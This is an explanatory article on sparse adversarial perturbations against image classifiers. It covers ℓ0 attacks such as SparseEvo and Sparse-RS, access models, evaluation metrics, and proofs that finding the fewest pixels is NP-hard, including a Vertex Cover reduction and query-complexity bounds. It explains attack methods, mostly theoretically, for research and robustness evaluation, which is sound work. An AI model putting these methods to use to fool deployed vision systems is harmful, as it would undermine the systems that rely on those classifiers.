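# Sparse adversarial perturbations: why the fewest pixels are hard to find, and how evolutionary search looks for them

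## What is a sparse adversarial perturbation?

A sparse adversarial perturbation is a change to a few pixels in an image that makes a classifier assign the image to the wrong class. The changed pixels may take any colour.

Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2022), in *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models*, give an example from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to train and compare classifiers. Their attack, an evolutionary search called SparseEvo, changed 78 of the 50,176 pixels in a photograph of a traffic light, less than 0.2% of them, and the classifier labelled it "street sign". The figure showing this example covers two networks of different design, and Vo and colleagues do not specify in the caption which one the 78 pixels misled.

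### Classifiers, scores and gradients

An image classifier takes the numbers that represent an image and returns a score for each class it was trained on. The class with the highest score is the predicted label. A greyscale image has one number per pixel, and a colour image has three, for the red, green and blue channels. Attack papers usually scale these numbers to lie between 0 and 1.

Modern classifiers are neural networks. In *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, Petersen and Zech (2024) define the basic unit, the neuron, as a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, passed through a fixed function. Neurons sit in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. Training finds the weights using the gradient, a list of slopes that show how fast the network's error would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. The training algorithm takes a small step in the direction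 that lowers the error, recomputes the slopes and repeats.

An attacker with access to the network can keep the weights fixed and compute the gradient for the image instead. For each pixel and channel, this gradient gives how fast a score would change if that value changed slightly. The attacker usually wants to lower the margin, which is the true class's score minus the highest other score. If the true class, "traffic light", scores 4.1 and the runner-up, "street sign", scores 3.2, the margin is 0.9. Once the margin falls below zero, a wrong class has the top score and the attack has succeeded.

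An image altered in this way is an adversarial example. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a hardly perceptible change, found by maximising the network's prediction error, could make a deep network misclassify an image. The same change could also mislead a second network trained on different data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described the perturbations as "small but intentionally worst-case". They differ from ordinary noise because somebody has searched for them. The definition has hardly changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates it with a picture of a panda that a network labels correctly and a second picture that looks identical to people but that the network mislabels.

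### What counts as small

"Small" needs a measure, and the choice of measure determines what sort of attack results. Three are common. The ℓ0 norm is the number of pixels that differ between the original and the altered image. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add the squares, take the root. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change. (The ℓ0 norm is not strictly a norm, because doubling a change leaves the count where it was, but the name has stuck.)

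Take a greyscale image of three pixels with values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and alter it in two ways.

| Altered image | Changes | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 | one pixel, by 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.25, 0.55, 0.85 | every pixel, by 0.05 | 3 | 0.087 | 0.05 |

The first alteration is smaller than the second by the ℓ0 norm but much larger by the other two norms. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) uses one template for all such limits, in which the attacker may add any perturbation whose norm is at most ε, provided that the resulting pixel values stay between 0 and 1. Setting ε = 1 with the ℓ0 norm allows the first alteration but not the second, and setting ε = 0.05 with the ℓ∞ norm does the reverse.

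Most early attacks used the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm and, as *SparseFool* (2018) notes, produced dense but imperceptible changes across the image. Sparse attacks tend to make fewer but more visible changes. In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2019) show a photograph in which their attack changed only 0.04% of the pixels, yet the changed pixels are plainly visible because nothing stops them from clashing with their surroundings. A small ℓ0 norm therefore means only that the change is confined to few places, and a person may still notice it. Croce and Hein argue that ℓ0 attacks are the more realistic threat in one respect. An ℓ∞ attack has to adjust every pixel and channel by a tiny amount, whereas an ℓ0 attack roughly tests what happens when camera pixels fail, or when there is dirt on a windshield or a sticker on an object.

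Changes to a colour image can be counted by pixel or by channel. If an attacker changes the red and blue values of one pixel, that is one changed pixel but two changed channel values. Croce and Hein count by pixel, so a pixel counts once whether one, two or all three of its channels differ. Some papers state the limit in features or input coordinates, and the reader has to check which count they mean, because a budget of 60 channel values covers 20 pixels changed in all three channels or 60 pixels changed in one channel each. Below, the ℓ0 norm always means the number of changed pixels.

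### Two forms of the task

Researchers pose the attacker's problem in two ways. In the minimum-norm form, the attacker looks for the misclassified image with the fewest changed pixels. Write x for the original image, y for its true class, x′ for the altered image and f for the classifier's predicted label. The task is then

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₀ subject to f(x′) ≠ y,

with all pixel values between 0 and 1. The answer for each image is a number of pixels.

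In the fixed-budget form, the question is whether changing at most k pixels can bring the margin below zero, with k set in advance. The answer for each image is yes or no, and the attacker gains nothing by using fewer than k pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) splits this search into two parts that behave quite differently: choosing which pixels to change, called the support, and choosing their new values.

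With a perfect solver, the two forms would be interchangeable, since an attack within k pixels exists exactly when the minimum is k or less. No practical attack is a perfect solver, partly because the minimisation is NP-hard. A reported minimum is therefore an upper bound, and a better search might succeed with fewer pixels. Likewise, when a fixed-budget attack fails, a successful perturbation may still exist within that budget.

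This also makes the two families of attack awkward to compare. *σ-zero* (2024), which introduced a minimum-norm attack of that name, handles the problem by discarding every perturbation larger than k and letting the attack stop early once k is known. Vo and colleagues instead adapted a fixed-budget attack, the gradient-based PGD₀, by running it at several budgets and keeping the best results.

### Targets and access

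An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, f(x′) ≠ y, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label t chosen beforehand, f(x′) = t. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so the smallest untargeted perturbation of an image is never larger than the smallest targeted one, and results from the two settings are not directly comparable. Targeted results also depend on which targets are chosen. Vo and colleagues attacked each image from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, towards all nine wrong classes, and each ImageNet image towards five classes drawn at random.

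Attacks also differ in how much of the model the attacker can see.

- A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients.
- A score-based attacker can only submit images and read off the scores. Some systems return the scores for all classes, others only the top label and its score.
- A label-only attacker submits images and receives the predicted class, with no score attached. The literature also calls this setting decision-based or hard-label.

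Each image submitted for an answer is one query. A score-based attacker learns more from a query than a label-only attacker does. In the earlier traffic light example, changing one pixel might move the scores from 4.1 and 3.2 to 3.9 and 3.3, reducing the margin from 0.9 to 0.6. A score-based attacker sees the drop and keeps the change. A label-only attacker gets "traffic light" both times, so it cannot tell this useful change from a useless one. A white-box attacker could have estimated the effect before trying the change.

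*RLGPA* (2026) groups current sparse attacks by the access to the model they need. PGD₀ and σ-zero are white-box. Sparse-RS, a random search over sets of pixels, and the one-pixel attack, an early evolutionary method, need scores. SparseEvo and Pointwise need only labels; Pointwise greedily restores original values while the image stays misclassified. The paper includes white-box attacks as a reference for how few pixels can suffice, but leaves them out of its query-count comparisons because they use gradients.

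Vo and colleagues point out that fewer queries make an attack cheaper and easier to repeat at scale, and that a service may flag a long run of nearly identical images as fraud. They also note that a company can block score-based attacks by returning only the label, which is the main reason for studying attacks that work without scores.

### How researchers measure success

Sparsity is the number of changed pixels divided by the total number of pixels in the image, so a lower sparsity means a smaller change. It allows comparison between images of different sizes, but it can mislead because the same sparsity means very different numbers of changed pixels in small and large images. The two most common image sizes in the literature are 32×32 (1,024 pixels), as in CIFAR-10, and 224×224 (50,176 pixels), the usual size for ImageNet.

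| Changed pixels | Sparsity at 32×32 | Sparsity at 224×224 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.00002 |
| 20 | 0.020 | 0.0004 |
| 50 | 0.049 | 0.001 |
| 78 | 0.076 | 0.0016 |
| 100 | 0.098 | 0.002 |

A sparsity of 0.002 is thus about 100 pixels of an ImageNet picture and about two pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture.

The attack success rate is the share of attacked images that the classifier gets wrong within a stated sparsity and query limit. Vo and colleagues run each attack to its query limit, record the sparsity it reaches on each image, and then calculate the success rate at several sparsity thresholds. They also report the median sparsity, because a few hard-to-attack images would distort an average.

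Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack, so it includes the mistakes the classifier made before the attack. Success rates usually cover only the images that the classifier originally labelled correctly. If a classifier labels 76% of test images correctly and an untargeted attack causes it to mislabel half of those, the attack's success rate is 50% and the classifier's robust accuracy is 38%.

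Robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports results for one ImageNet model, a transformer called XCiT, with a budget of 50 pixels. Sparse-RS left 40.3% of the images unbroken, while sparse projected gradient descent, a white-box attack, left 30.5%. The Sparse-RS figure therefore overstated the model's robustness by at least 9.8 percentage points. For this reason, the current evaluation standard, sparse-AutoAttack, combines two versions of the white-box attack with Sparse-RS and counts an image as broken if any of the three breaks it.

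A fair comparison between attacks has to account for how much computation each step takes. A white-box step needs a backward pass to obtain the gradient, in addition to the forward pass that produces the scores. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* counts the backward pass as two forward passes. In σ-zero's comparisons, Sparse-RS gets twice as many steps as the white-box attacks.

### Two ways to process an image

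A convolutional network, or CNN, slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, a filter multiplies the values in a fixed neighbourhood, often three pixels by three, by its weights and adds them up, using the same weights at every position. The next layer does the same to the outputs of the first, so the area that feeds into a single value grows with depth. After two such layers, it is five pixels by five. Oregon State University's *Exploration 4.2* describes the result as a progression from simple edges to complex objects. One changed pixel alters at most nine positions in the output of a three-by-three filter, and its influence spreads further with each layer. The CNN that Vo and colleagues attacked on ImageNet is ResNet-50.

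A vision transformer (ViT), introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), starts by cutting the image into square patches. A 224×224 image yields 196 patches of 16×16 pixels. The network flattens each patch into a list of 768 numbers and multiplies it by a learned matrix to get a vector called a token. It then adds a learned position embedding, which marks where the patch came from, and puts an extra token, called the class token, at the front of the sequence. The layers that follow use self-attention, which computes each token's new value as a weighted combination of all the tokens, near or far. *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (Kang, 2026) explains that convolution selects neighbours by distance in the image, while attention selects them by similarity of content. After the last layer, the network computes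 the scores from the class token.

The two designs therefore differ most in their early layers. Dosovitskiy and colleagues stress that locality is built into every layer of a CNN, while a ViT has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data. Houlsby and Weissenborn (2020) report in *Transformers for Image Recognition at Scale* that the lower layers of a trained ViT capture both local and global features, while those of a CNN capture only local ones. A single changed pixel enters a ViT through one token, and the first attention layer can pass its effect to all the others. The 78 pixels of the traffic-light example could all fall in one 256-pixel patch, or each could fall in a different patch.

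## Is finding the fewest pixels NP-hard, and what exactly has been proved?

Finding the fewest pixels is NP-hard for neural networks in general. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proved that deciding whether changing k inputs can alter a network's output is NP-complete. The proof uses inputs that are 0 or 1, but the same construction works for pixels of any shade. The result concerns the worst case over all networks, and the problem is easy for some simpler classifiers. Papers on sparse attacks usually cite other work for the claim of NP-hardness.

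### P, NP and reductions

Complexity theory deals mostly with yes-or-no questions, so it uses the fixed-budget form of the task: can changing at most k pixels change the label? A fast way to answer this question also gives a fast way to find the minimum, by binary search. Each answer halves the range of possible k, so an image of 50,176 pixels takes about 16 questions.

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The k-pixel question is in NP for digital images because the altered image serves as the proof, and an algorithm can check it by counting the changed pixels and running the classifier once. Every problem in P is also in NP.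 Whether NP contains any other problems is an open question, though Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) note in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* that it is generally believed to.

A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time translation that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. A fast method for B would then also solve A quickly, so B is at least as hard as A. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Because reductions can be chained, a proof of NP-hardness needs only one, starting from a problem already known to be NP-hard. To show that the pixel problem is NP-hard, one therefore has to turn a known NP-hard problem into a pixel problem, not the reverse.

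### Why a large number of supports proves nothing

There are about 9.3 × 10¹² ways to choose 5 pixels from the 1,024 in a CIFAR-10 image, and about 4 × 10⁷⁵ ways to choose 20 from the 50,176 in an ImageNet image. A machine that tested a million of these pixel sets a second, with only one choice of colours for each set, would need about three and a half months for the CIFAR-10 image and about 10⁶² years for the ImageNet image.

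These numbers make it impractical to try every possibility, but they don't rule out a faster method. For example, twenty names have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, yet a computer can alphabetise them almost instantly without trying each one.

One published proof for the ℓ0 norm relies on a count of this kind. In *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees for the L0 Norm*, Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018) state as a theorem that it is NP-hard to compute how many pixels can change before some adversarial example appears. In their proof, they consider a grid search that tries every support and, for each pixel in it, 1/ε evenly spaced values. Over all support sizes, this takes about (1 + 1/ε)ⁿ runs of the network for an image with n pixels. With ε = 0.25, which they used in their experiments, and the 784 pixels of an MNIST handwritten digit, that is 5⁷⁸⁴, or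 roughly 10⁵⁴⁸ runs.

The calculation gives the running time of grid search alone, so it cannot establish NP-hardness, which concerns every algorithm. Proving NP-hardness takes a reduction, which the proof does not contain. Ruan and colleagues also conclude that the problem is harder for the ℓ0 norm than for the ℓ2 norm or the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the sizes of all changes), because grid search needs only (1/ε)ⁿ runs for those. This comparison is also limited to grid search. The problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks, as the theorem claims, but for a reason that its proof does not give.

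### Where the usual citations lead

Papers on sparse attacks often state that the ℓ0 problem is NP-hard and cite SparseFool or *GreedyFool* (2020), both of which introduce attacks. GreedyFool uses the gradient to select promising pixels, then drops the less important ones.

*SparseFool* contains no hardness proof and cites three earlier papers: Blumensath and Davies (2008) on iterative thresholding for sparse approximations, Nikolova (2013) on least squares with an ℓ0 penalty, and Patrascu and Necoara (2015) on ℓ0-regularised convex optimisation. These papers study sparse approximation rather than classifiers. A typical task is to take a given matrix A and vector b and find a vector r with few non-zero entries such that Ar equals, or nearly equals, b.

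Sparse approximation is NP-hard in general, but this does not automatically make sparse attacks NP-hard. In sparse approximation, the vector r has to satisfy many equations at once, while an untargeted attack only has to push one margin below zero. The linear classifiers discussed later show that sharing the ℓ0 norm is not enough to make both problems NP-hard. To prove that sparse attacks are NP-hard, a paper has to reduce a known NP-hard problem to the problem of attacking a classifier.

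### From Vertex Cover to a ReLU network

Barceló and colleagues give such a reduction from Vertex Cover, a classic NP-complete problem about graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges). The problem asks whether some set of at most k vertices touches every edge.

The reduction ends in a network of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs max(0, z), where z is the neuron's weighted sum plus its constant. When inputs are 0 or 1, max(0, 1 − x) computes NOT, and max(0, x₁ + … + xₘ − (m − 1)) computes AND, since it equals 1 only when all m inputs are 1. OR can be built from these, because "u or v" means "not (not-u and not-v)". A ReLU network can therefore compute any logical formula, and building it takes polynomial time.

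With the algebra tidied up, the translation of a graph goes like this:

1. Create one input pixel for each vertex. A value of 1 means that the vertex is in the chosen set. The original image is all zeros.
2. For each edge between vertices u and v, compute h = max(0, 1 − xᵤ − xᵥ). This is 1 if neither end of the edge is in the set, and 0 otherwise.
3. Add up the h values of all edges to get H, and compute z = max(0, 1 − H). This is 1 if the set touches every edge, and 0 otherwise.
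4. Output class 1 if 2z − 1 ≥ 0, and class 0 if not.

As long as the graph has at least one edge, the all-zero image is in class 0. Flipping some pixels to 1 moves it to class 1 exactly when the corresponding vertices touch every edge. So at most k flips can change the label if and only if the graph has a vertex cover of size at most k. The network needs about one hidden neuron per edge, so it can be built quickly from the graph. A fast algorithm for the k-flip question would therefore give fast algorithms for Vertex Cover and every other problem in NP.

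Consider a graph with four vertices A, B, C and D and edges AB, AC, BC and CD, so that A, B and C form a triangle and D is joined only to C. The edge columns in this table give the values of h.

| Flipped pixels | AB | AC | BC | CD | z | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
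| B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

No single flip changes the label, because even C, which touches three edges, misses AB. Of the six possible pairs, only A with C and B with C change it. The smallest perturbation therefore has two pixels, the same size as the smallest vertex cover.

Pixels in real images can also take values between 0 and 1, but this doesn't affect the minimum number that must change. The label changes only if z is at least ½, which requires H to be at most ½. Then each h is also at most ½, so xᵤ + xᵥ is at least ½ for every edge, and at least one of the edge's two pixels is no longer 0. The changed pixels therefore still form a vertex cover. This makes the ℓ0 problem NP-hard for ReLU networks on greyscale images, and also on colour images, since a network can give two of the three channels zero weight.

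The theorem is about the whole family of ReLU networks, and the network in its proof grows with the graph. It does not establish how long it takes to attack one trained network of fixed size, such as ResNet-50. Vision transformers usually replace the ReLU with a smoother function, so the theorem as stated does not cover them.

The number k has to grow too. With k fixed at 5, an image has fewer than n⁵ supports, and for 0/1 inputs trying them all takes polynomial time, though it may be slow. There might still be an algorithm whose running time grows rapidly with k but only slowly with the size of the network. Vertex Cover has such an algorithm, which takes time proportional to 2ᵏ times the size of the graph, so a reduction from Vertex Cover cannot rule one out for networks.

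Barceló and colleagues address this with parameterised complexity, which treats k separately from the rest of the input. For networks of 3t + 3 layers whose weights have few digits, they prove that the problem is at least as hard as every problem in level t of a hierarchy of complexity classes. The hardest problems in each of these classes probably have no such algorithm. If the levels really differ, the problem is harder in this sense for networks of 36 layers than for networks of six.

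### Classifiers that make the problem easy

A single linear threshold unit puts an image in class 1 if w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b ≥ 0, and in class 0 otherwise. Suppose the original image is in class 1. A pixel's gain is the most that changing it can lower the sum. If the pixel's weight is positive, the gain is wᵢxᵢ, from setting the pixel to 0. If the weight is negative, the gain is |wᵢ|(1 − xᵢ), from setting the pixel to 1. Gains add up, so the best k pixels are those with the k largest gains. The attacker sorts the pixels by gain and changes them in order, largest first, until the sum falls below zero.

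For example, let the weights be 3, −5 and −2, the pixels 1, 0 and 1, and b = 6. The sum is 7 and the gains are 3, 5 and 0. Changing the middle pixel brings the sum down to 2, and changing the left one as well brings it to −1, so the minimum is two pixels.

Barceló and colleagues prove that this method is optimal for 0/1 inputs, and the same argument works for greyscale inputs. An ImageNet-sized image has 4 × 10⁷⁵ supports of 20 pixels whatever the classifier, but here the method only has to sort 50,176 numbers, which takes milliseconds. The hardness in the Vertex Cover proof therefore comes from the classifier, which can require many conditions to hold at once, and not from the ℓ0 norm alone.

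Decision trees are easy as well. A tree tests one input at a time and follows the matching branch until it reaches a label. An algorithm can work upwards from the labels and record, at each test, the fewest flips that lead from there to a different label. To find this number, it adds 1 to the value of the branch that the original image would not take, then keeps the smaller of the two branches' values. The value at the top of the tree is the fewest flips needed to change the image's label.

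Artelt and colleagues collect many such results from research on counterfactual explanations, which explain a decision by the smallest change to the input that would have reversed it. Mathematically, this is the attacker's problem with a friendlier purpose. Some of the entries in their overview are:

| Classifier | Finding the smallest change |
|---|---|
| Linear threshold unit | polynomial time |
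| Decision tree | polynomial time |
| ReLU network | NP-complete |
| k-nearest neighbours, 0/1 inputs | NP-complete |
| Ensemble of linear threshold units | NP-complete |
| Ensemble of trees with added outputs | NP-hard |

A nearest-neighbour classifier labels an input by the labels of the closest stored examples, and an ensemble combines the outputs of several models. A single linear unit or tree is easy to attack, but combinations of them are hard. Almost all the results assume 0/1 inputs. When inputs are continuous, the difficulty can depend on the norm. For nearest neighbours, the overview lists the problem as solvable in polynomial time under the ℓ2 norm but NP-complete under the ℓ1 norm.

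### Targeted attacks on a linear classifier

An untargeted attack is still easy on a linear classifier with many classes, which computes one weighted sum per class and picks the highest. The margin over each rival class is linear, and only one margin has to fall below zero, so the attacker can sort the pixels once per rival and keep the smallest set of pixels found.

A targeted attack has to make the target class beat every other class at once. This requirement is enough to encode Set Cover, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether k or fewer sets from a given collection together contain every element. Vertex Cover is a special case in which each set consists of the edges that touch one vertex.

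Set Cover can be turned into a targeted attack on a classifier with one pixel per set, one class per element, and a target class t whose score is always 0. The score of an element's class is ½ minus the sum of the pixels whose sets contain that element. The original image is all black, so every element's class would score ½. Raising the constant to ¾ for one of these classes breaks the tie and makes that class the original label.

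If the changed pixels leave some element uncovered, that element's class still scores at least ½, and the classifier does not output t. If they cover every element, setting them all to 1 lowers the score of every element's class to −¼ or below, and the classifier outputs t. The smallest targeted attack therefore changes exactly as many pixels as there are sets in the smallest set cover.

For the four-vertex graph, the classes are AB, AC, BC, CD and t, with AB as the original label. Setting A and C to 1 gives the edge classes scores of −¼, −1½, −½ and −½, so t wins with 0. Changing only one pixel cannot make t win. If any wrong label counts, one pixel is enough, because setting A to 1 lowers AB to −¼ while BC and CD stay at ½.

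The derivation requires the number of classes to grow with the number of elements in the Set Cover problem. A classifier with CIFAR-10's ten classes can encode only nine elements this way, and a Set Cover problem that small is trivial. ImageNet's thousand classes allow 999 elements.

### Verification and the other norms

The first hardness results for ReLU networks covered problems that limit the size of the changes, not their number. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a solver that checks whether a ReLU network can violate a stated property, and tested it on a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) credits Katz and colleagues with proving that deciding linear properties of such networks is NP-complete, and shows that the problem remains NP-complete for untargeted ℓ∞ attacks. It extends the result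 to other ℓp norms with p above 0, which excludes counting changed pixels (p = 0).

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) adapts a proof by Katz and colleagues to show that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard when every input can move within its own interval. The attacker may alter every pixel in this case too. These theorems are good evidence that ReLU networks are hard to analyse, but a claim that finding the fewest pixels is NP-hard needs the Vertex Cover reduction or a similar proof.

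*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* also distinguishes finding an adversarial example, which is NP-complete, from proving that none exists, which is coNP-complete. (coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers are easy to check.) The difference matters whenever somebody reports a smallest perturbation. One run of the classifier confirms that a 78-pixel change works, but confirming that 77 pixels would not have been enough requires ruling out every set of 77 pixels with every possible colouring.

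Solvers for such proofs exist, but they are slow. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports that Reluplex can take a few hours to verify a network with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons at a single data point. For pixel counts, *FocusBranch* (2026) uses branch and bound, which splits the possible perturbations into groups and discards a group as soon as a lower bound on the margin shows that no perturbation in it can succeed. Tighter bounds save more work, but in the worst case the number of groups grows exponentially.

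### How close can a fast algorithm come?

An attacker might settle for nearly the fewest pixels. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within (1 − o(1)) ln n times the smallest ℓ1 perturbation of a ReLU network with n neurons, where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2, but the theorem describes growing n, so the bound need not hold at any particular size.

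The proof starts from Set Cover, for which earlier researchers had established the same logarithmic limit. It first treats the simpler case of 0/1 inputs, where the ℓ1 norm is the number of flipped inputs, so the theorem already applies to pixel counts in this case. The network has one input per set, one hidden neuron per element, and an output that is positive only when the chosen sets cover every element.

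With continuous inputs, the proof for the ℓ1 norm needs an extra step, because grey pixels can give a smaller norm than white ones. Covering the three edges of a triangle takes two vertices, which gives an ℓ1 norm of 2. Setting all three pixels to ½ also gives each edge a total of 1, but the norm is only 1.5. Weng and colleagues therefore add a layer that ignores intermediate shades. Under the ℓ0 norm, three half-grey pixels still count as three, so the simpler network without that layer is enough to extend the logarithmic limit to pixels of any shade.

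Another version of the result rests on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that a list of conditions holds, each involving at most three variables. If the hypothesis is true, then for some constant c between 0 and 1, no algorithm that runs in time 2 to the power o(nᶜ) can achieve the logarithmic factor.

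These results apply to the worst case. Weng and colleagues' own fast method produced guaranteed lower bounds within a factor of two to three of the exact minimum on small networks under the ℓ∞ norm.

Artelt and colleagues prove a far more drastic limit, but for a different objective. They take a model h with a numerical output and 0/1 inputs, and minimise

(h(x′) − y′)² + λ·θ,

where y′ is the desired output, θ is the cost of the change, such as the number of flipped inputs, and λ is a positive weight. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm comes within a factor of 2^p(n) of the optimum, for any polynomial p. They prove this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, for tree ensembles and for nearest-neighbour models.

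The proof turns a 3-SAT problem into a model that outputs 0, the desired output, if the input meets all the conditions, and at least some huge number M otherwise. Even an algorithm with a very weak guarantee must avoid a penalty of M², which it can do only by solving the 3-SAT problem. The difficulty is therefore in reaching the desired output at all, and the number of flipped inputs has little effect on it.

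Attackers of image classifiers rarely have that difficulty. Any photograph that the classifier assigns to another class is a valid solution, though it may change more pixels than necessary. It differs from the original in at most n pixels, the total number in the image, and the minimum is at least one, so its pixel count is within a factor of n of the minimum. Once the attacker has such a photograph, an exponential limit cannot apply to pixel counts.

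The guarantee may still be poor. Suppose a network has 100 inputs that encode a 3-SAT problem and 10,000 extra inputs. In the starting image, the 100 inputs do not solve the problem and the extra inputs are all 0. Let the label change if the 100 inputs solve the problem or the extra inputs are all 1. A misclassified image is easy to find, by setting every extra input to 1. But the minimum is at most 100 flips if the 3-SAT problem has a solution, and exactly 10,000 if it has none. A fast algorithm that always came within a factor of 99 of the minimum could tell these cases apart, and so solve 3-SAT quickly. With more extra inputs, the same argument rules out any factor n^c with c below 1, where n is now the number of inputs. For 0/1 inputs and arbitrary ReLU networks, a fast algorithm can therefore guarantee little more than the wasteful photograph does.

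### Computing time and the number of queries

These theorems concern the computing time needed by an attacker who has the network's weights. An attacker who sees only the network's output labels must also get information about the network by querying it, and the number of queries this takes does not depend on whether P equals NP.

*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) treats black-box and white-box access as two ends of one scale, since the attacker learns the classifier exactly as the number of queries grows without limit. The paper's lower bound on the queries needed to match the best white-box attack depends on the entropy of the classifier's decision boundaries, which measures how uncertain the attacker is about where they lie. For sparse attacks, a simple count already gives an exponential bound.

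Suppose an image has n pixels, all black, and S is a secret set of k of them. A linear threshold unit gives weight +1 to each pixel in S and −1 to every other pixel, and the label changes when the weighted sum is at least k − ½. This happens only for images whose pixel values differ by a total of at most ½ from the image that is white on S and black elsewhere. A white-box attacker can read S from the weights. A label-only attacker gets the original label for every other image it queries, and each such answer rules out at most one candidate for S.

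In the worst case, the attacker has to try nearly all the candidates, and there are about 4 × 10⁷⁵ for 20 pixels out of 50,176. If k is half of n, the number of candidates grows exponentially with n. Neither a faster computer nor a proof that P = NP would help, because the attacker lacks the weights, not computing time.

The problem remains even if the attacker has a misclassified image to start from. Suppose a second unit changes the label whenever the pixel values add up to more than n/2. The attacker can now start with an all-white image and turn pixels back to black one by one, but the original label returns at the halfway mark, and the attacker has learned nothing about S from the queries up to that point.

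Scores can make the search much easier. If the single threshold unit returned its weighted sum, the attacker could change one pixel at a time, work out each weight from the change in the sum, and sort the pixels by weight. This takes 50,177 queries for an ImageNet-sized image. But scores help only if they change before the label does. In the four-vertex network, flipping C covers three of the four edges, yet z stays at its original value of 0.

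## If the problem is NP-hard, why do attacks succeed so often?

Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm finds the smallest perturbation for every network and every image. An attacker needs much less than that.

The Vertex Cover reduction sets a network's weights from a graph. Trained networks learn their weights from photographs and may be much easier to attack. The attacker also does not need the smallest set of pixels. The 78-pixel change to the traffic light succeeds whether the minimum is 78 or 20.

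Attacks may also succeed because many small sets of pixels work. If one in 10,000 sets of 20 pixels works, an attacker who picks sets at random, and can find the right colours for each, needs about 10,000 attempts. The linear classifier with a secret set S, discussed above, is the opposite extreme, because only one set of k pixels works.

### Few classes in a space of many dimensions

*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (Shamir, Safran and colleagues, 2019) argues that small sets of changes that fool a classifier are a natural result of dividing a space with very many dimensions among a few classes. The paper counts changed input values (the Hamming distance) rather than changed pixels.

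The argument begins with b flat boundaries, or hyperplanes. Each boundary works like a linear threshold unit, and the sign of its weighted sum shows which side a point lies on. Twenty boundaries can divide the space into 2²⁰ cells, about a million, one for each pattern of signs. Changing one coordinate of the point changes each sum by the size of that change times the boundary's weight for that coordinate. Suppose two boundaries have sums of 3 and −2, and the attacker wants the first to be negative and the second positive. If a coordinate has weights of −0.1 and 0.2, raising it by 40 changes the sums to −1 and 6.

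If the weights are random, an input with exactly the right b signs probably exists once the number of inputs n exceeds 2ᵇ, which is about a million for b = 20. If the attacker changes two inputs, a much smaller n is enough, because the two can be mixed in any proportion and each pair reaches 2b sign patterns. There are about n²/2 pairs, so n only has to be around √(2ᵇ/b), or about 230 for b = 20. Shamir and colleagues could not prove this estimate, because pairs that share an input reach some of the same patterns. In their simulation with 250 inputs, the pairs reached about 35% of the million patterns, and the share rose quickly as n increased.

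A ReLU network is more complicated, but it is still linear in pieces. As long as no ReLU switches on or off, each score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. For a network with m classes, the attack goes as follows:

1. Take the original image x and any image y from the target class. Move in a straight line from x to y and record the m scores along the way. They trace a path made of straight segments.
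2. Return to x, choose m + 1 inputs and freeze all the others.
3. Work out how to change the chosen inputs so that the scores move along the recorded path. In the current linear piece, this only means solving m linear equations.
4. Continue until a ReLU switches or the path bends, then solve the new equations and go on.

If the search reaches the end of the path, the altered image has exactly the same scores as y but differs from x in at most m + 1 inputs. The search may have changed those inputs thousands of times, and by large amounts, without increasing the number of inputs that differ. Under the ℓ2 norm the small changes would add up, so the argument works only for ℓ0.

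Matching m scores takes m adjustable inputs. The extra input keeps the search from getting stuck where crossing a ReLU boundary would reverse its direction and send it straight back. The search can still stall partway along the path if its steps keep getting shorter. Shamir and colleagues list this as an open problem, which leaves a gap in the argument, although Daniely and Schacham later refer to the result as proved. The argument also requires that the equations always have a solution, which is almost certain for weights in general position, and that inputs can be exact real numbers of any size.

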